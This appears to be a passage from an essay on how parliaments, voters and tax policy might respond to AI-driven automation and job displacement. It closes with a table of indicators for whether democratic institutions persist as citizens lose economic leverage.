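Parliaments have begun to discuss AI and work, but mostly as an opportunity. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used language models to analyse 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. The share of speeches about AI and work grew over the period but was still below 1 percent in 2026. When speakers proposed a response, they most often wanted to encourage the technology.

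| Proposed response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Worker voice, limits on surveillance, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, lifelong learning |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

Whether this counts as the response Boix predicted depends on how much automation one expects. He lists retraining and regulation among the things governments might do, and together these make up 42 percent of the mentions. But neither would replace people's income under full automation. Compensation would, and politicians mention encouraging AI about 24 times as often. (The true gap is perhaps a little smaller for anyone interested in redistribution, because Chueri and Törnberg count robot taxes as regulation.)

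Party politics may also weaken the link between voters' fears and policy. Earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support the radical right. In these speeches, however, radical-right parties promote AI, as the mainstream right does, and the radical left pushes most clearly to restrict it. Governing parties are also more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg account for party family, country and year. A party that demands limits in opposition might therefore become less keen on them in office.

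American politics looked similar in May 2026, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. Most state AI bills on labour concerned workplace surveillance or automated decisions such as hiring, and no bill dealt with job displacement on the scale that AI companies predict. But Chueri and Törnberg note that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez pushed for stronger measures by introducing legislation for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres.

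Voters are divided about AI. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that a significant portion expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers. It argues that whether politicians can use AI for partisan gain will depend on who the public believes will win and lose from it. The political science preprint found that many people worried about their own jobs but a majority were optimistic about AI overall, and that answers changed with how the survey framed the issue. It attributes these mixed responses to conflicting forecasts, since models differ widely on which occupations are most vulnerable.

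Early AI adoption may even have made some voters more content. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) found in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* that adoption raised the Democratic vote in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, partly because local economies improved. Voters evidently respond to AI's local effects, but if the gains come first, that response gives politicians little reason to prepare for later losses.

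*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a serious backlash once unemployment has risen by two percentage points and people blame AI. The essay itself calls this threshold arbitrary. The threshold is based on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Those estimates come from recessions, when the whole economy was doing badly.

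If the prediction is roughly right, a late response might still come in time. Unemployment of 6 or 7 percent would leave most adults at work, and they could still strike, quit and pay taxes. Voters would be too late only if automation then advanced so fast that they lost their leverage before parliament could act, or if AI's owners already had enough influence to stop parliament from acting.

They would also have to win something that lasts. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should start taxing AI output by the token (a small unit of text that language models process) before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It cites oil states as evidence, but wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Gulf citizens live well on shared oil money but cannot remove their rulers, which is the more relevant warning.

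A token tax might not provide lasting revenue either. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), nearly all income eventually goes to capital, but the share earned by AI services shrinks toward zero because physical hardware or human input becomes the scarce resource. A token tax would then raise hardly any revenue, and the government would have to tax capital more broadly.

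The same paper compares a basic income with giving everyone capital. The two can produce the same distribution of income, but a basic income keeps pace with capital income only if the government keeps raising it, and owners of capital have reason to lobby against that. Suppose the payments start at 30 percent of capital income and grow by 3 percent a year, while capital income grows by 10 percent. After twenty years the payments would equal only 8 percent of capital income, although nobody had voted to cut them. Recipients would still be about 80 percent better off than at the start, so they might not object.

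OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund partly financed by AI firms, and Anthropic has raised similar ideas. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that such offers are unlikely to settle the matter, because the major social contracts of the past came out of conflict between groups that could hurt each other. If so, voters need to bargain while they still have something to withhold.

### What each view predicts

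Continued elections in the early stages of automation would not show which of the two views is right, because democracy can look stable until its citizens' leverage falls below a threshold. Changes in what citizens get from government would be more revealing, especially in the countries that automate first.

Taxes on capital are a possible sign, but the rate matters more than the revenue. Suppose labour and capital each receive half of an income of 100, and the government taxes labour at 30 percent and capital at 20 percent. It collects 15 from labour and 10 from capital. If labour's share falls to 30 percent, it collects 9 from labour and 14 from capital. Revenue from capital has risen by 40 percent without any political decision, while total revenue has fallen from 25 to 23. To make up the difference, the government would have to tax capital at almost 23 percent.

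Even a higher tax rate would be ambiguous, because a dictatorship needs money too. The evidence for persistence would be stronger if a majority raised the tax against the owners' opposition and spent the money on people who had nothing to withhold. No single observation in the table would settle the question, but several pointing the same way in countries with similar institutions would be hard to dismiss.

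| What to observe as automation advances | If institutions persist | If political power follows leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate on capital as the labour share falls | Rises at least enough to replace lost taxes on wages, even when owners object | Stays flat or falls, or rises mainly to fund the state itself |
| Payments to people without work | Keep pace with national income | Fall behind it, even if they still buy more each year |
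| Issues on which most voters and the very rich disagree | Voters win about as often as before | Voters win less often, first where automation has gone furthest |
| Democracies with similar institutions but different levels of automation | Erode at similar rates | The more automated ones erode sooner |
| Control of automated police and weapons | Legislatures and courts keep a veto | Executives or suppliers gain sole control |
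| Governments that lose elections in countries needing few soldiers | Leave office as before | Refuse to leave more often |
| Countries where democracy has eroded | Voters can still reverse the damage | Reversals become rare |
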